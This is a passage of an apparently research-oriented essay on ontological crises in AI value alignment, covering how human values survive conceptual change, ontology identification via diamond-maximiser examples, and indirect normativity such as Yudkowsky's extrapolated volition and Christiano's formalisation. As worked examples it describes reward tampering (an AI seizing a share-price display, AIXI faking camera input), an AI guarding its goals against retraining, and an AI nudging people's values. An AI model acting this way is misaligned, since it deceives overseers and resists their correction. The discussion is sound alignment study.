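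I find no gap in the claim that an explanation exists, but it may be an explanation of the wrong thing.

If Dai is right, people still love their dogs after learning about cells because they never restated that love in terms of cells. Studying people would then show how they avoid translating their values.

One participant in a related discussion suggested that people start carrying values from one concept to another long before they hear of cells. A child knows the family dog as a shape, a bark, a smell and a companion, and comes to care about it under all these descriptions. Learning that the dog is made of cells then adds one more description. This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that old concepts coexist with new ones. It is less helpful when the descriptions no longer refer to the same thing, as would happen if someone copied the dog.

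Some commenters on Turner and Pope's argument doubted that human kindness could be a model for AI, since evolution gave people empathy for reasons that won't apply to a machine. Defenders replied that the Wright brothers didn't have to evolve a bird, and that the aerodynamics that keeps birds in the air also made much more powerful machines possible. The analogy supports studying people closely, but it is much harder to tell whether a value has survived a change of concepts than whether an aeroplane has left the ground.

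One defender also argued that there is room to improve on ordinary people. Choosing the most aligned person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, since each bit halves the number of candidates and log₂(1000) ≈ 10. If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, the defender reasoned, the underlying mechanism can probably go further. But bits measure how strict the selection was, not how far the trait can go. For example, the tallest man in a thousand is over 20 centimetres taller than average, which doesn't show that anyone could be five metres tall.

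### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

Turner and Pope argued that a mechanism must exist, but others have tried to describe one. The posts collected in *Concept Safety* treat concepts and ontologies as tools for achieving our values. Their writer, Kaj Sotala, begins with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The value of a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

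V(s) = E[Σ γᵏrₖ], summed over the coming steps k

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, E means the expected amount, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a heap of money is fifty steps away. The heap is worth 0.99⁵⁰ (about 0.61) times as much to the agent as it would be in hand, whether it is in front of the agent or behind. The agent therefore has reason to group both situations under one concept, "money within reach". It also has reason to group a heap on the moon with a heap near another star, because both are worth practically nothing to it.

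As evidence, Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, its internal representations of two positions tended to be close together when the positions had similar value, even if they looked different on the screen.

On his account, a concept that people repeatedly associate with rewards takes on a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and they start to value it for its own sake. A child whose parents praise her for sharing eventually likes to share without praise. When the world or their picture of it changes, people can redraw the concept to best serve their other values, as Congress did with land.

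Sotala also considers a physicist who learns that location is not well defined in quantum mechanics. She doesn't conclude that she can safely step out of a sixth-floor window, because redefining location wouldn't change what she would feel when she landed, and she still wants to be healthy and see her friends.

A reader asked how people can redraw concepts to serve their values if the crisis has left those values undefined. Sotala replied that most crises don't reach the core values, which he suspected are feelings such as being loved, safe or competent. That explains why people cope so well, but it comes close to defining a goal over an agent's inputs, an idea de Blanc rejected. An AI that copied only this mechanism might keep the woman content while neglecting her secretly miserable brother.

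### Preferences that harden with age

The reader of Dai's who expected adults to patch their values, and their children to acquire new ones, offered this "armchair" evolutionary psychology. If a tribe admires hunters and a child turns out to be good at hunting, the child will probably come to want to be a hunter. Children acquire preferences to fit their particular environment, so they acquire them in that environment's concepts. As they grow up, they explore less and rely more on what they have learned.

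Another reader doubted that values harden. He argued that staying flexible has almost no downside, and that adults who move to a new town or change jobs soon care about new people and forget most of the old ones. He allowed that emigrants often go on favouring people from their original culture, even strangers, which fits the hypothesis better. Sotala mentions possible evidence that people permanently absorb the norms of the culture they live in between the ages of about 9 and 15.

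If the hypothesis is right, the mechanism is a poor one to copy, because it would give an AI sensible values for the world it was trained in and ad hoc fixes for whatever came later. Developers could imitate generational change by training a new system whenever the concepts changed. But the reader thought that the values of people alive today might be impossible to reconcile with those of a sufficiently advanced future, which would be a failure for designers who want human values to last.

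### Many selves with loose values

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, William Gillis (2016) thinks people get through ontological crises because they hold their values loosely. He concedes that a few people react to a major change in worldview with suicide or by joining a cult, but he finds it impressive that most carry on.

He thinks of a person as many overlapping selves. The self that fetches coffee in the morning has different thoughts and desires available from the self that walks home in the evening, and people also carry rough models of their friends' points of view. When the person makes an unsettling discovery, all these selves work on it separately. Some get stuck and others find a way to go on, and the successful responses spread as the selves merge again. The drawback is that the person never has a single fixed utility function.

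Gillis concludes that if this is the only way through an ontological crisis, any mind that can do pioneering science must let its values drift. An AI with a fixed goal of making paperclips could then never make the discoveries it would need to take over the world, but an AI whose values had drifted to something stranger might.

Most of the argument depends on the "if." De Blanc's corridor robot replaced its world model and kept its goal of standing at the right end. It is only a toy example, but it shows that drift isn't logically necessary. Gillis also explains how a person survives a crisis, not how a value does. If the self that copes best is the one that stopped caring about something, the person will come through healthy but without that value. The designers of a Friendly AI want a guarantee that the value survives.

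### Instincts that people keep consulting

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, gives a more detailed mechanism in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He thinks people have two learning algorithms. One updates their beliefs without changing their desires, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses innate rewards to update their desires, so someone who enjoys a new activity wants to do it again.

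His account of compassion shows how a desire could reach something quite new:

1. Innate circuits recognise other people by simple signs, such as faces, voices and touch.
2. While those signs are present, the brain trains a model that recognises when a person is there.
3. When the signs are absent, the training stops, but the model keeps running and responds to thoughts about people.
4. The thought of someone suffering can therefore hurt, even if the sufferer is far away and has no face.

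Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though he would never see the aliens and nobody would ever know. If the training had continued while he thought about absent people, he might have learned that harming them has no bad consequences for him.

When a new situation fits only part of a concept, people think about it from several angles, consulting these instincts each time, until they know how they feel. An AI with a learned concept of "human flourishing" but no such instincts might form its preference almost at random. Byrnes thinks people overlook this danger because "flourishing" largely means "good". They use their whole moral sense to judge whether something counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend well to new situations.

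This is the most specific of the proposals, though Byrnes presents his account of the brain as a simplified hypothesis and offers no plan for implementing it. A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar cases, using intuitions they picked up from human writing and later training. Byrnes had anticipated this reply, arguing that human writing includes a lot of science fiction, so scenarios that sound strange may be familiar to the model, while the real future may be as foreign to it as the present would be to an ancient Egyptian.

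The same commenter thought that morality comes much more from culture and argument than from instinct. He wrote that almost nobody objected to slavery until the eighteenth century, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. That overstates the case, since Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery in the fourth century. But most slaveholders kept their slaves despite seeing their faces and hearing their voices, which should have set off Byrnes's mechanism.

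### Telling the accounts apart

The four accounts are compatible in places, but they suggest different answers about who would change after learning something new. Suppose people of all ages who enjoy lobster read the evidence that lobsters feel pain:

| Account | Who would be most likely to stop boiling lobsters alive |
|---|---|
| Concepts as tools | People for whom stopping serves other things they value, such as being a considerate host |
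| Hardening with age | Children and teenagers, while older people make an exception for lobsters |
| Many selves | People who waver from day to day before they settle |
| Consulted instincts | People who picture a lobster in distress and find that it upsets them |

Researchers could test these differences, for instance by giving some readers a list of criteria and showing others a film of an injured lobster. But the table makes the accounts look more definite than they are. Sotala admits that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make novel predictions.

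### Stable because they are weak

One commenter told Turner that human values aren't particularly stable. People are limited, and they call whatever has stayed the same within those limits "our values". If they could rewrite their own minds and become far more intelligent, different parts would stay the same.

Turner asked whether someone who could choose among pills that change his values, and who understood what each would do, would really take one that left him with almost the opposite of his old values. Presumably he wouldn't. The commenter agreed that he had put the point badly and gave another example, in which an AI runs a company and its reward depends on the share price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the display that reports the price. The AI never chose to change its values,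 and its reward function stayed the same throughout.

The example makes the objection much stronger. People's values may likewise seem to fit the world only because nobody has the power to separate the two. Another commenter doubted that a person who had always been able to destroy any opponent would care much about others. Defenders of the design pointed to loving parents, who have great power over their children, and to vegans, who care about animals that can't repay them. These are good counterexamples to the claim that power always removes concern. But parents and vegans still live among people who could stop them from doing terrible things, while people might not be able to stop an AI.

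### Contraception, judged before and after

The commenter's human example was contraception. For most of history, wanting sex and wanting children went together closely enough that people seldom had to find out how much they valued each. Reliable contraception separated them. By present standards, sex without children mostly looks like a fair continuation of what people wanted all along. But the commenter pointed out that some people still strongly disagree, and that a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. He thought people tend to identify their "true values" afterwards, from whichever values they kept.

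Turner replied that the two desires probably came from different past rewards, so contraception didn't corrupt a single goal. He may be right about how the desires arose, but that doesn't tell us whether separating them was faithful to what people valued.

The churches give a clearer example, because they had to write their answers down. Anglican bishops condemned contraception in 1920, and in 1930 allowed it to married couples with a sound moral reason. In 1968 Pope Paul VI overruled most of his advisers and taught that couples may not deliberately separate the two purposes of sex, uniting the couple and creating children. Both churches started from much the same idea of marriage, learned about the same techniques, and claimed to be faithful to what they had always valued.

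Asking people afterwards whether their values changed for the better doesn't settle such cases, because successfully brainwashed people would also say yes. When someone on a forum wondered why ontological crises don't seem to happen to humans, another reader answered that they do, but that each change looks good by the moral standards that came with it. Byrnes makes a similar point about people who say they have grown older and wiser. A cynic would say that they define wisdom to fit whatever values they ended up with.

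Sotala's proposal for an AI that learns human values is vulnerable to this problem. The AI would first map what a person finds rewarding and which concepts carry good or bad feelings, then use the map to rank outcomes. If it was unsure about some future, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living there, and so how much they would come to value it. A future that changed people so that they liked it would therefore score well. To guard against this, Sotala adds that the AI should also check whether the person, judging by their present values, would approve of its plans, including any plan to rewrite their brain.

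The safeguard helps, but a strict version would rule out too much. A slaveholder in 1750 might have refused any influence that would turn him against slavery. A better test may be whether the earlier person could have made sense of the reasons for the change. A farmer in 1850 could have understood that his ownership of the air was meant to protect his use of the land. It is much less clear whether a bishop in 1850 would have accepted the reasons his successors gave in 1930.

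### Whose adaptation to copy

Even a complete account of the mechanism might therefore explain why people disagree without showing which of them to copy. Sotala expects something like this. In his model, people settle a moral conflict by considering it from different sides until one feels right, and the losing intuitions may become weaker. The order in which people face two dilemmas can then determine what they conclude about both. Sotala suggests that an AI might use this flexibility to nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values allow it.

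Choosing the most aligned person in a thousand doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever chooses must know what counts as aligned. Turner and Pope hope to understand value formation well enough to make an AI care about diamonds, pressing green buttons, or human welfare. Even if they succeed, someone will still have to decide which concept of welfare the AI should use when the present one breaks down.

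The commenter who raised contraception agreed that people adapt their values with some skill, and he wanted to automate that skill. He thought designers should copy the method and not the instincts behind it. He suggested that people grasp numbers below five by instinct but invented a procedure for addition that works for numbers of any size. Carey's account of counting gives him some support, since children get past their instinctive grasp of small numbers by using a list of number words that other people made. But when two people add the same numbers and get different answers, they can find the mistake, which may not be possible when they adapt their values differently. Turner had a different proposal, which was to learn the principles by which people form values without copying the resulting values.

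Sotala was hopeful about building such an AI. The abstract of his 2015 paper, published by MIRI (the later name of the Singularity Institute), suggests that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, so an AI using similar rules might learn similar concepts. Researchers could test part of this approach on historical cases. They could train a language model only on texts written before 1900, add one of the proposed mechanisms, explain aeroplanes to it and ask who owns the air. An answer close to the Supreme Court's would be some evidence that the mechanism adapts values as people do. The contraceptive pill would be a harder test to mark, because the Anglican bishops and the Pope disagreed about contraception and researchers would have to choose whose answer to use as the standard.

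## Second design: tie the AI's goal to human concepts

Anyone who wants to copy how humans adapt has to choose whose way of adapting to copy, the bishops' or the Pope's. Designers could instead leave the psychology unexplained, attach the AI's goal to concepts people already have, and try to keep it attached whatever the AI later comes to believe. An AI meant to keep people safe would then go on protecting the same people after it had replaced its entire theory of physics.

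To tie the AI's goal to human concepts, the designers must find the things they mean inside the AI's world model. Researchers call this ontology identification. Nobody had done it for Dai's coin robot, so new physics made the robot crash.

### Counting diamonds

MIRI's researchers studied the problem using a goal with no moral content, which was to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also assumes the AI has unlimited computing power.

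Even so, the designers may face two kinds of ignorance. They may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the unknown substrate. Or they may know what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the AI's model, which is the unknown representation. A chemist whose textbook is in a language she can't read has only the second problem, because she knows what diamonds are but can't tell which words refer to them.

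Suppose an AI's designers, working around 1900, know about atoms but not nuclei. The AI's model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. Their program counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. This works until the AI adopts a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, which has no type-6 objects. Intuitively, a carbon atom was always a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and the AI should now count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and claims that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's translation map is arguably one, though it works only for models small enough to list.

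Nuclear physics also raises the question of whether a diamond made from carbon-14 counts as diamond, which the old goal did not address. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight, so it weighs more, though it forms the same chemical bonds. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but have a smaller frontal cortex and no capacity for recursive language. Someone could know every fact about those brains and still have to decide how much to care. Arbital suggests that researchers might set such decisions aside and first work out how an AI could rebind its goal if carbon-12 were the only carbon. That is a sensible way to make progress, but it postpones the decisions that people find hardest.

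Physics could also change again. Physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may lie underneath. In the discussion of *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, one commenter was reassured that such upheavals have become less frequent, which suggests that the current ontology fits a large part of the world fairly well. Another asked how anyone could tell, since nobody can measure that fit directly. The reply was that if science works as intended, each further upheaval should take more effort to reach. This is reassuring about the concept of carbon but less so about the concept of a person, which a copying machine would unsettle without any change in fundamental physics.

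### An AI that believes only in atoms

AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises its reward signal, considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. The best of these programs may well represent diamonds, but AIXI uses only their predictions about its inputs and rewards. There is also no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. If its builders rewarded it for seeing diamonds, it could put pictures of them in front of its camera.

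Arbital next considers an agent that can imagine only universes of classical atoms, all represented in one format so that its designers can run their counting program on any future it considers. Because the agent can't imagine the real universe, the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the input to the agent's camera. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in our universe.

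More evidence wouldn't help. Roughly, the agent ranks each action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(h) U(h, a), summed over the hypotheses h

Universes made of quarks have probability zero, so they add nothing to any action's score. An agent that believed in quarks but gave every quark universe the same utility would rank its actions the same way as this one. In effect, this agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Yudkowsky had warned against taking the same attitude to warmth, but here the programmers have built it in by accident.

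Designers today could use quantum mechanics in place of classical atoms, but the same thing would happen if quantum fields turned out to be made of something else. A realistic AI would also use several levels of description, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of how to reason with such multi-level maps, even with infinite computing power. Arbital also predicted that trouble would start long before an AI discovered what lies beneath quarks, because the AI may first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

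### Category 803,844

Designers might do better to restrict the AI to explanations that people can read. If its model had to consist of objects, causes and categories, the best explanation of the world might include a category for diamond, say number 803,844, and the designers would only have to find it. The restriction could fail, because a language rich enough to describe the world can also describe a computer running an unreadable program.

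If the model stays readable, a program could look for diamond by its description and repeat the search whenever the model changes. Arbital's example is a search for things made of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, each joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The Xs are electrons, the Ys protons and the Zs neutrons. But this description fits only carbon with six neutrons, and about 1.1% of natural carbon has seven. The chance that an atom and its four neighbours all have six is 0.989⁵, or about 0.95. Around 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond therefore wouldn't count, and the AI would have a reason to rebuild every diamond it found.

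The designers could instead define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the camera also causes the picture, and a jeweller could cause one with a piece of cut glass. Arbital describes a stranger problem, which it calls Christiano's hack. A very capable AI might think that distant superintelligences are simulating many AIs just like it, in which case the most likely cause of its pictures would be whatever those superintelligences chose.

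When the AI finds several candidates, Arbital recommends that it ask the programmers rather than average over the candidates, the way de Blanc's robot did for its middle cell. But the AI then needs a concept of the programmers that still applies after its own discoveries. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms and it can find only quantum fields, it no longer knows whom to ask.

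A commenter on Arbital disagreed, arguing that whatever process taught the AI what a programmer is should also teach it what a programmer is under new physics. The commenter thought the whole difficulty came from the example of diamond, which is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, an approach everyone agrees won't work for real human values. The argument is persuasive for programmers, who will go on answering questions under any physics, but less persuasive for concepts when nothing in the AI's training settles how to apply them.

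*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives a reason to expect such differences, arguing that ontology identification is several problems of unequal difficulty. Some involve a change in the level of detail, as when physicists moved from atoms to subatomic particles. Others involve context, since a pointing finger may be harmless in one culture and an insult in another. Identifying diamond is probably one of the easier problems.

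### Training a robot to want diamonds

Alex Turner, who thought researchers should study how people come to care about dogs, applied the idea to diamonds. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, skipped the definition and proposed to produce the value by training:

1. Developers train a large model on data with more diamonds in it than usual, including records of people walking towards diamonds because they want them. The model acquires a human-like concept of diamond before it has a goal.
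2. They put it in control of a robot, reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or other shiny white objects.
3. They set it harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, always with a diamond at the end, so that its growing abilities serve the same value.
4. Once it understands its own training, it protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would lead to fewer of them.

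In Turner's story, the AI eventually kills everyone, which he accepts for the sake of the exercise. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds, not a perfect maximiser. He thought the plan avoided awkward questions about purity and molecular structure, because the AI steers towards typical diamonds and doesn't need an exact definition of a diamond.

John Wentworth objected that human trainers make mistakes. If they reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, then "looks like a diamond to people" predicts the reward better than "diamond" does, and further training will strengthen that concept. Turner expected the robot to end up valuing both real diamonds and things that look like diamonds to people, without much harm. Wentworth also pointed out that a robot rewarded for approaching diamonds may want to be near them but not to make more, and might even dislike diamonds that are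 far away.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, expected the training to make the AI want many related things, such as glitter, cut stones and being near diamonds. When the AI becomes clever enough to examine itself, it has to settle the conflicts among these wants, and the result could depend heavily on how it does so. In his human parallel, most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such people might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about those they can.

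Turner answered that as long as diamonds dominate the AI's decisions, it will reject any new goal that it expects to produce fewer of them. This works if the AI can tell which futures contain diamonds, but an AI that doesn't know whether carbon-14 counts can't tell whether a new goal would produce fewer diamonds.

Turner listed a catastrophic ontological shift among his open questions. An AI that thought it was a robot might learn that it runs on servers in many places, and it's unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it. Another commenter said the plan amounts to a claim about ontological shifts, and thought it too good to be true. Turner didn't see why that should stop it from working, since some people may have kept their values in the same way as they learned.

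### What human values refer to

Wentworth had described the human side of the problem in his 2020 essay on pointers, which in programming are stored addresses that lead to data. He argued that human values depend on hidden (or latent) variables in a person's model of the world. The woman with the secretly miserable brother, for instance, cares about his happiness, which is a variable in her model, and has no opinion about his particles.

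An AI with a better model may have no such variable. It might predict everything the brother does from his nerve cells, but its designers would still need a pointer from her variable to something in that model. Sometimes there is nothing for it to point to, as with the happiness of ancestors who no longer exist.

Wentworth hopes that different kinds of minds will learn many of the same abstractions because the world makes those abstractions useful, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that this will hold for only some concepts. An advanced AI will probably keep a human-like concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. Its theoretical concepts are likely to become alien, because physics has changed enormously since the ancient Greeks while the concept of a dog has not. One forum commenter similarly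 expected people and AI systems to agree about trees, but thought happiness might not be a natural concept for a mind unlike ours.

Pain and the self are hard to place on either side, because people learn both as everyday concepts but look for a theory when they have to decide whether a fetus feels pain or whether a copy of a person is the same person.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* gives the hypothesis some mathematical support. Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone toss a bent coin 1,000 times. Alice explains the results by the coin's bias, which meets two conditions:

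- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the bias, the first 500 tosses give no further information about the last 500.
- **Redundancy:** either half of the tosses is enough to work out the bias, usually to within about four percentage points.

Bob has never thought about bias and explains the tosses by something else, perhaps the shape of the metal. If his explanation also satisfies mediation, the theorem guarantees that the bias in Alice's model is approximately a function of Bob's variable, so a translation exists.

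The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Call the two sets of observations X₁ and X₂, Alice's variable R and Bob's variable M. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But each of them reveals R, and two independent things can't both reveal the same quantity if that quantity varies. So R doesn't vary once M is fixed, which means that M determines R. When the conditions hold only roughly, the errors add up:

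H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M. The first term on the right measures how far mediation fails, and the other two measure how far redundancy fails. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

The guarantee covers less than the designers need. It applies only if Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. The theorem doesn't show how to find Bob's variable inside a network with billions of numbers, or that the things people value meet the conditions. The errors are averages over everything the two agents expect to see, and a one-in-a-million case hardly affects an average, so Alice and Bob could meet the conditions almost perfectly and still disagree about every rare case.

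The difficult cases for human values are often ones in which redundancy breaks down:

| Concept | Clues that normally agree | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | How it bonds; what it weighs | Carbon-14 |
| Pain | Whether someone reports it; whether she minds it | Asymbolia |
| The same person | Her body; her memories | Copying |

Copied minds don't exist yet, so they don't affect the average error. A powerful AI could make them common, and we couldn't use an average measured beforehand to judge how well the translation works then.

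### What trained models have in common

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models converge on a shared picture of the world as they improve. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues built a program that translates between the internal codes of different text models, without training it on pairs of codes for the same text. It could hardly have worked unless the codes had a similar structure. The same year, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out. Sixty-six dimensions captured most of the pattern in these judgements, and people could interpret many of them.

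Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Chen Shani and colleagues found that language models group things into much the same broad categories as people, but are poor at matching people's judgments of which members are typical. That is a warning for this design, because typicality concerns how a concept applies towards its edges. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to give the forces involved, its answers followed no sensible law of gravity. Someone looking inside the model for the physicist's concept of force might not have found it.

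Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested a tool that researchers use to look inside language models. They trained it more than once on the same model, with different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30% of the features matched across runs. The fault may lie in the tool and not the model, but designers need a tool that finds the same concepts each time they train it.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity between models rise with model size, whether or not the models have more in common. When they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but the models still matched in which items are each other's close neighbours.

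So designers have fairly good reason to expect a usable concept of diamond in a large model, and less reason to expect one of anything contested. Most of these models learned from human writing or photographs, so they may share concepts because people supplied them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the possibility that learning a language includes learning its ontology. The concept's origin matters little to the designers, at least until the AI learns mainly from its own experiments.

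### Valuing only through the original concepts

As a simpler variant, one forum commenter wondered whether designers could permanently tie an agent's values to its original ontology. The agent could build any model for prediction, but it could assign value only through the concepts it began with. The commenter added that people seem to do this, as Dai had also suspected.

Anchoring has two advantages. It fixes only the concepts the AI uses for valuing, which helps address the concern in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* that locking an AI's ontology might limit what it can learn. It also prevents the AI from deciding after some discovery that human beings don't exist and ceasing to protect them.

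But anchoring doesn't remove the need for translation. If the diamond-maker plans in terms of quantum fields, it has to describe the result in terms of atoms before it can value the plan, which requires the same link between fields and atoms as before. It could avoid this by imagining how the result would look and applying its old concept to the picture, but then a good fake would score as well as a diamond. People often judge by appearances, and this usually works because hardly anyone tries to fool them. A capable AI searching through millions of plans could easily find one that produces a convincing fake.

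Even a perfect translation wouldn't help Anna, who was going to wake up as two people. An AI serving her could describe both copies cell by cell, but all three rules about who counts as her fit her concept of herself equally well. Tying the AI's goal to human concepts would prevent it from adopting a new concept that fits only one of them.

A hand-written concept might return an error at this point, as the coin robot's did. A concept inside a trained network returns a number for any input, so the AI would carry on with no sign that the question had no answer. If both copies score close to 1 as Anna and the AI adds up their welfare, it will value a thousand Annas about a thousand times as much as one, which gives it a reason to make them. If both score close to 0, the AI will treat the copying as her death and try to prevent it.

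The example of Turner's robot suggests that an AI could limit the damage by aiming only for typical cases. An AI that makes ordinary diamonds needn't classify carbon-14, and one that helps ordinary people and copies nobody needn't count Annas. For a cautious designer, this may be the best version of anchoring. But it decides the question against anyone who wants to be copied, and the AI can't avoid untypical cases that already exist, such as fetuses and lobsters.

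### Which human concept to point at

Designers who choose this approach to avoid studying people will still have to study them, because they must decide which concept to point at, and one person may have several, as the biology professors and the Tibetan monastics did. A pointer to what the monastics meant by "self" could refer to the idea they professed or the one they acted on. People also differ from one another, even about what is alive.

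If the capacity view is right, the designers could point at a concept and rely on people's method of extending it to new cases, but they would still have to describe that method. If the open-problem view is right, even a perfect pointer would lead to a concept with gaps. Those gaps hardly matter for diamonds, since somebody can declare that carbon-14 counts, but they matter a great deal to a surgeon who asks whether a 20-week fetus is in pain. An AI that had located her concept of pain exactly could tell her much about the fetus's brain that she doesn't know. But if her concept doesn't settle whether pain requires somebody who knows they are in pain, the AI's copy won't either.

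## Third design: leave the question to better judgement later

An AI that copied a surgeon's concept of pain would also copy the gaps in it. Its designers could instead tell it to do what the surgeon would want if she knew more and had thought about pain for much longer. They wouldn't have to translate every concept in advance or explain how people adapt their values, because in hard cases the AI would defer to better judgement than anyone has now.

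### Fred's diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

In the box example, only one fact separates Fred's decision from his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and claims to be protecting other people. Suppose someone could look inside Fred's mind and see that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, though this takes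 a longer chain of inference than the box example did.

He proposed doing this for everyone at once. Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. In his version, they also become more like the people they wish they were, and grow up further together. The AI then acts on the wishes they share, though a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.

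Three rough measures show how far to trust the result. Spread is high if Fred could easily end up wanting any of several different things. Muddle is high if he would complain whatever he got. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is today. When a conclusion is distant or uncertain, the AI should heed it as a warning more readily than it acts on it. For example, people's remote future selves might well prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the results are too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

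Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, from which the AI could ask what people would rather put in its place. He revised parts of it within two days and came to doubt that the rules about agreement belonged in the AI's first program. Muehlhauser and Helm supported the general approach in a 2012 paper on machine ethics, recommending theories that define what is good for people by what they would prefer under ideal conditions.

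### A person with unlimited time

Yudkowsky's essay describes what the procedure should achieve but not how to program it. Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, attempted a precise definition. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what to value instead of telling it what to value. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a single person:

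1. Record a great deal about the person's brain, and define H as the simplest model that fits the records.
2. Define T as an imaginary environment in which H has as much time and computing power as it wants.
3. Let H think for as long as necessary and then return a number.
4. Tell the AI to make that number as large as possible.

The person in T might, for instance, work out what the AI will do with the world, and return a higher number the better she judges the outcome to be. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler version as a utility function, in which w is a possible world:

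U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI only has to estimate what H would conclude, so nobody has to run the computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is a definite number although no one could ever count those primes. If the AI can follow the reasoning people can follow, it should already expect H to condemn torture.

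Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI. When someone later asked in *What is paul-boxing?* what to call the proposal, he said he had been calling it "explicit" extrapolation, because one sees what a person would actually do in a favourable environment.

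Neither proposal explains how anyone gets from an old concept to a new one. Turner and Pope wanted to study people to find that mechanism, but these designers rely on human thinking as a whole, including whatever mechanism it contains. If people have the general ability that de Blanc hoped for, H has it too. Otherwise, H has to work out the answer through philosophy, though with far more time than any philosopher has had.

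### Pain that nobody remembers

Suppose Maria, who needs an operation, tells an AI doctor that she doesn't want to be in pain. Her concept of pain has always covered both the experience itself and what she has to live with afterwards. A new drug separates the two by leaving patients in agony during the operation and then erasing every memory of it. An ordinary anaesthetic would prevent the agony but is riskier. Does the new drug give her what she wanted?

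A doctor could ask Maria. But the AI also has to write a rule for accident victims who arrive unconscious, so it must work out what people like her would want.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI first considers what people would want if they understood the drug. If almost all of them would refuse it as soon as someone explained it, spread and distance are both low, and the AI chooses the anaesthetic. But if, after years of thought, some would conclude that forgotten agony is as bad as any other and others that it hardly matters, the AI leaves the question to people. In the meantime it would probably avoid the new drug, because it heeds warnings more readily than recommendations.

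Christiano's AI estimates how likely H is to conclude that forgotten pain counts in full. Suppose the agony is 100 units of harm if it counts and none if it doesn't, and the anaesthetic's risk is 50 units. If the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the agony counts, the new drug has an expected harm of 70, so the AI uses the anaesthetic. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the expected harm is 40, so it uses the new drug. It never has to ask, though asking may be a good way to improve its estimate.

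The corridor robot's 0.496 looked like a probability, but there may have been no fact that it could be the probability of. Christiano's definition provides such a fact, because H either would or wouldn't conclude that forgotten pain counts. The arithmetic is therefore legitimate, but whether H's conclusion is worth following depends on how H would reach it.

### Alone in the computation

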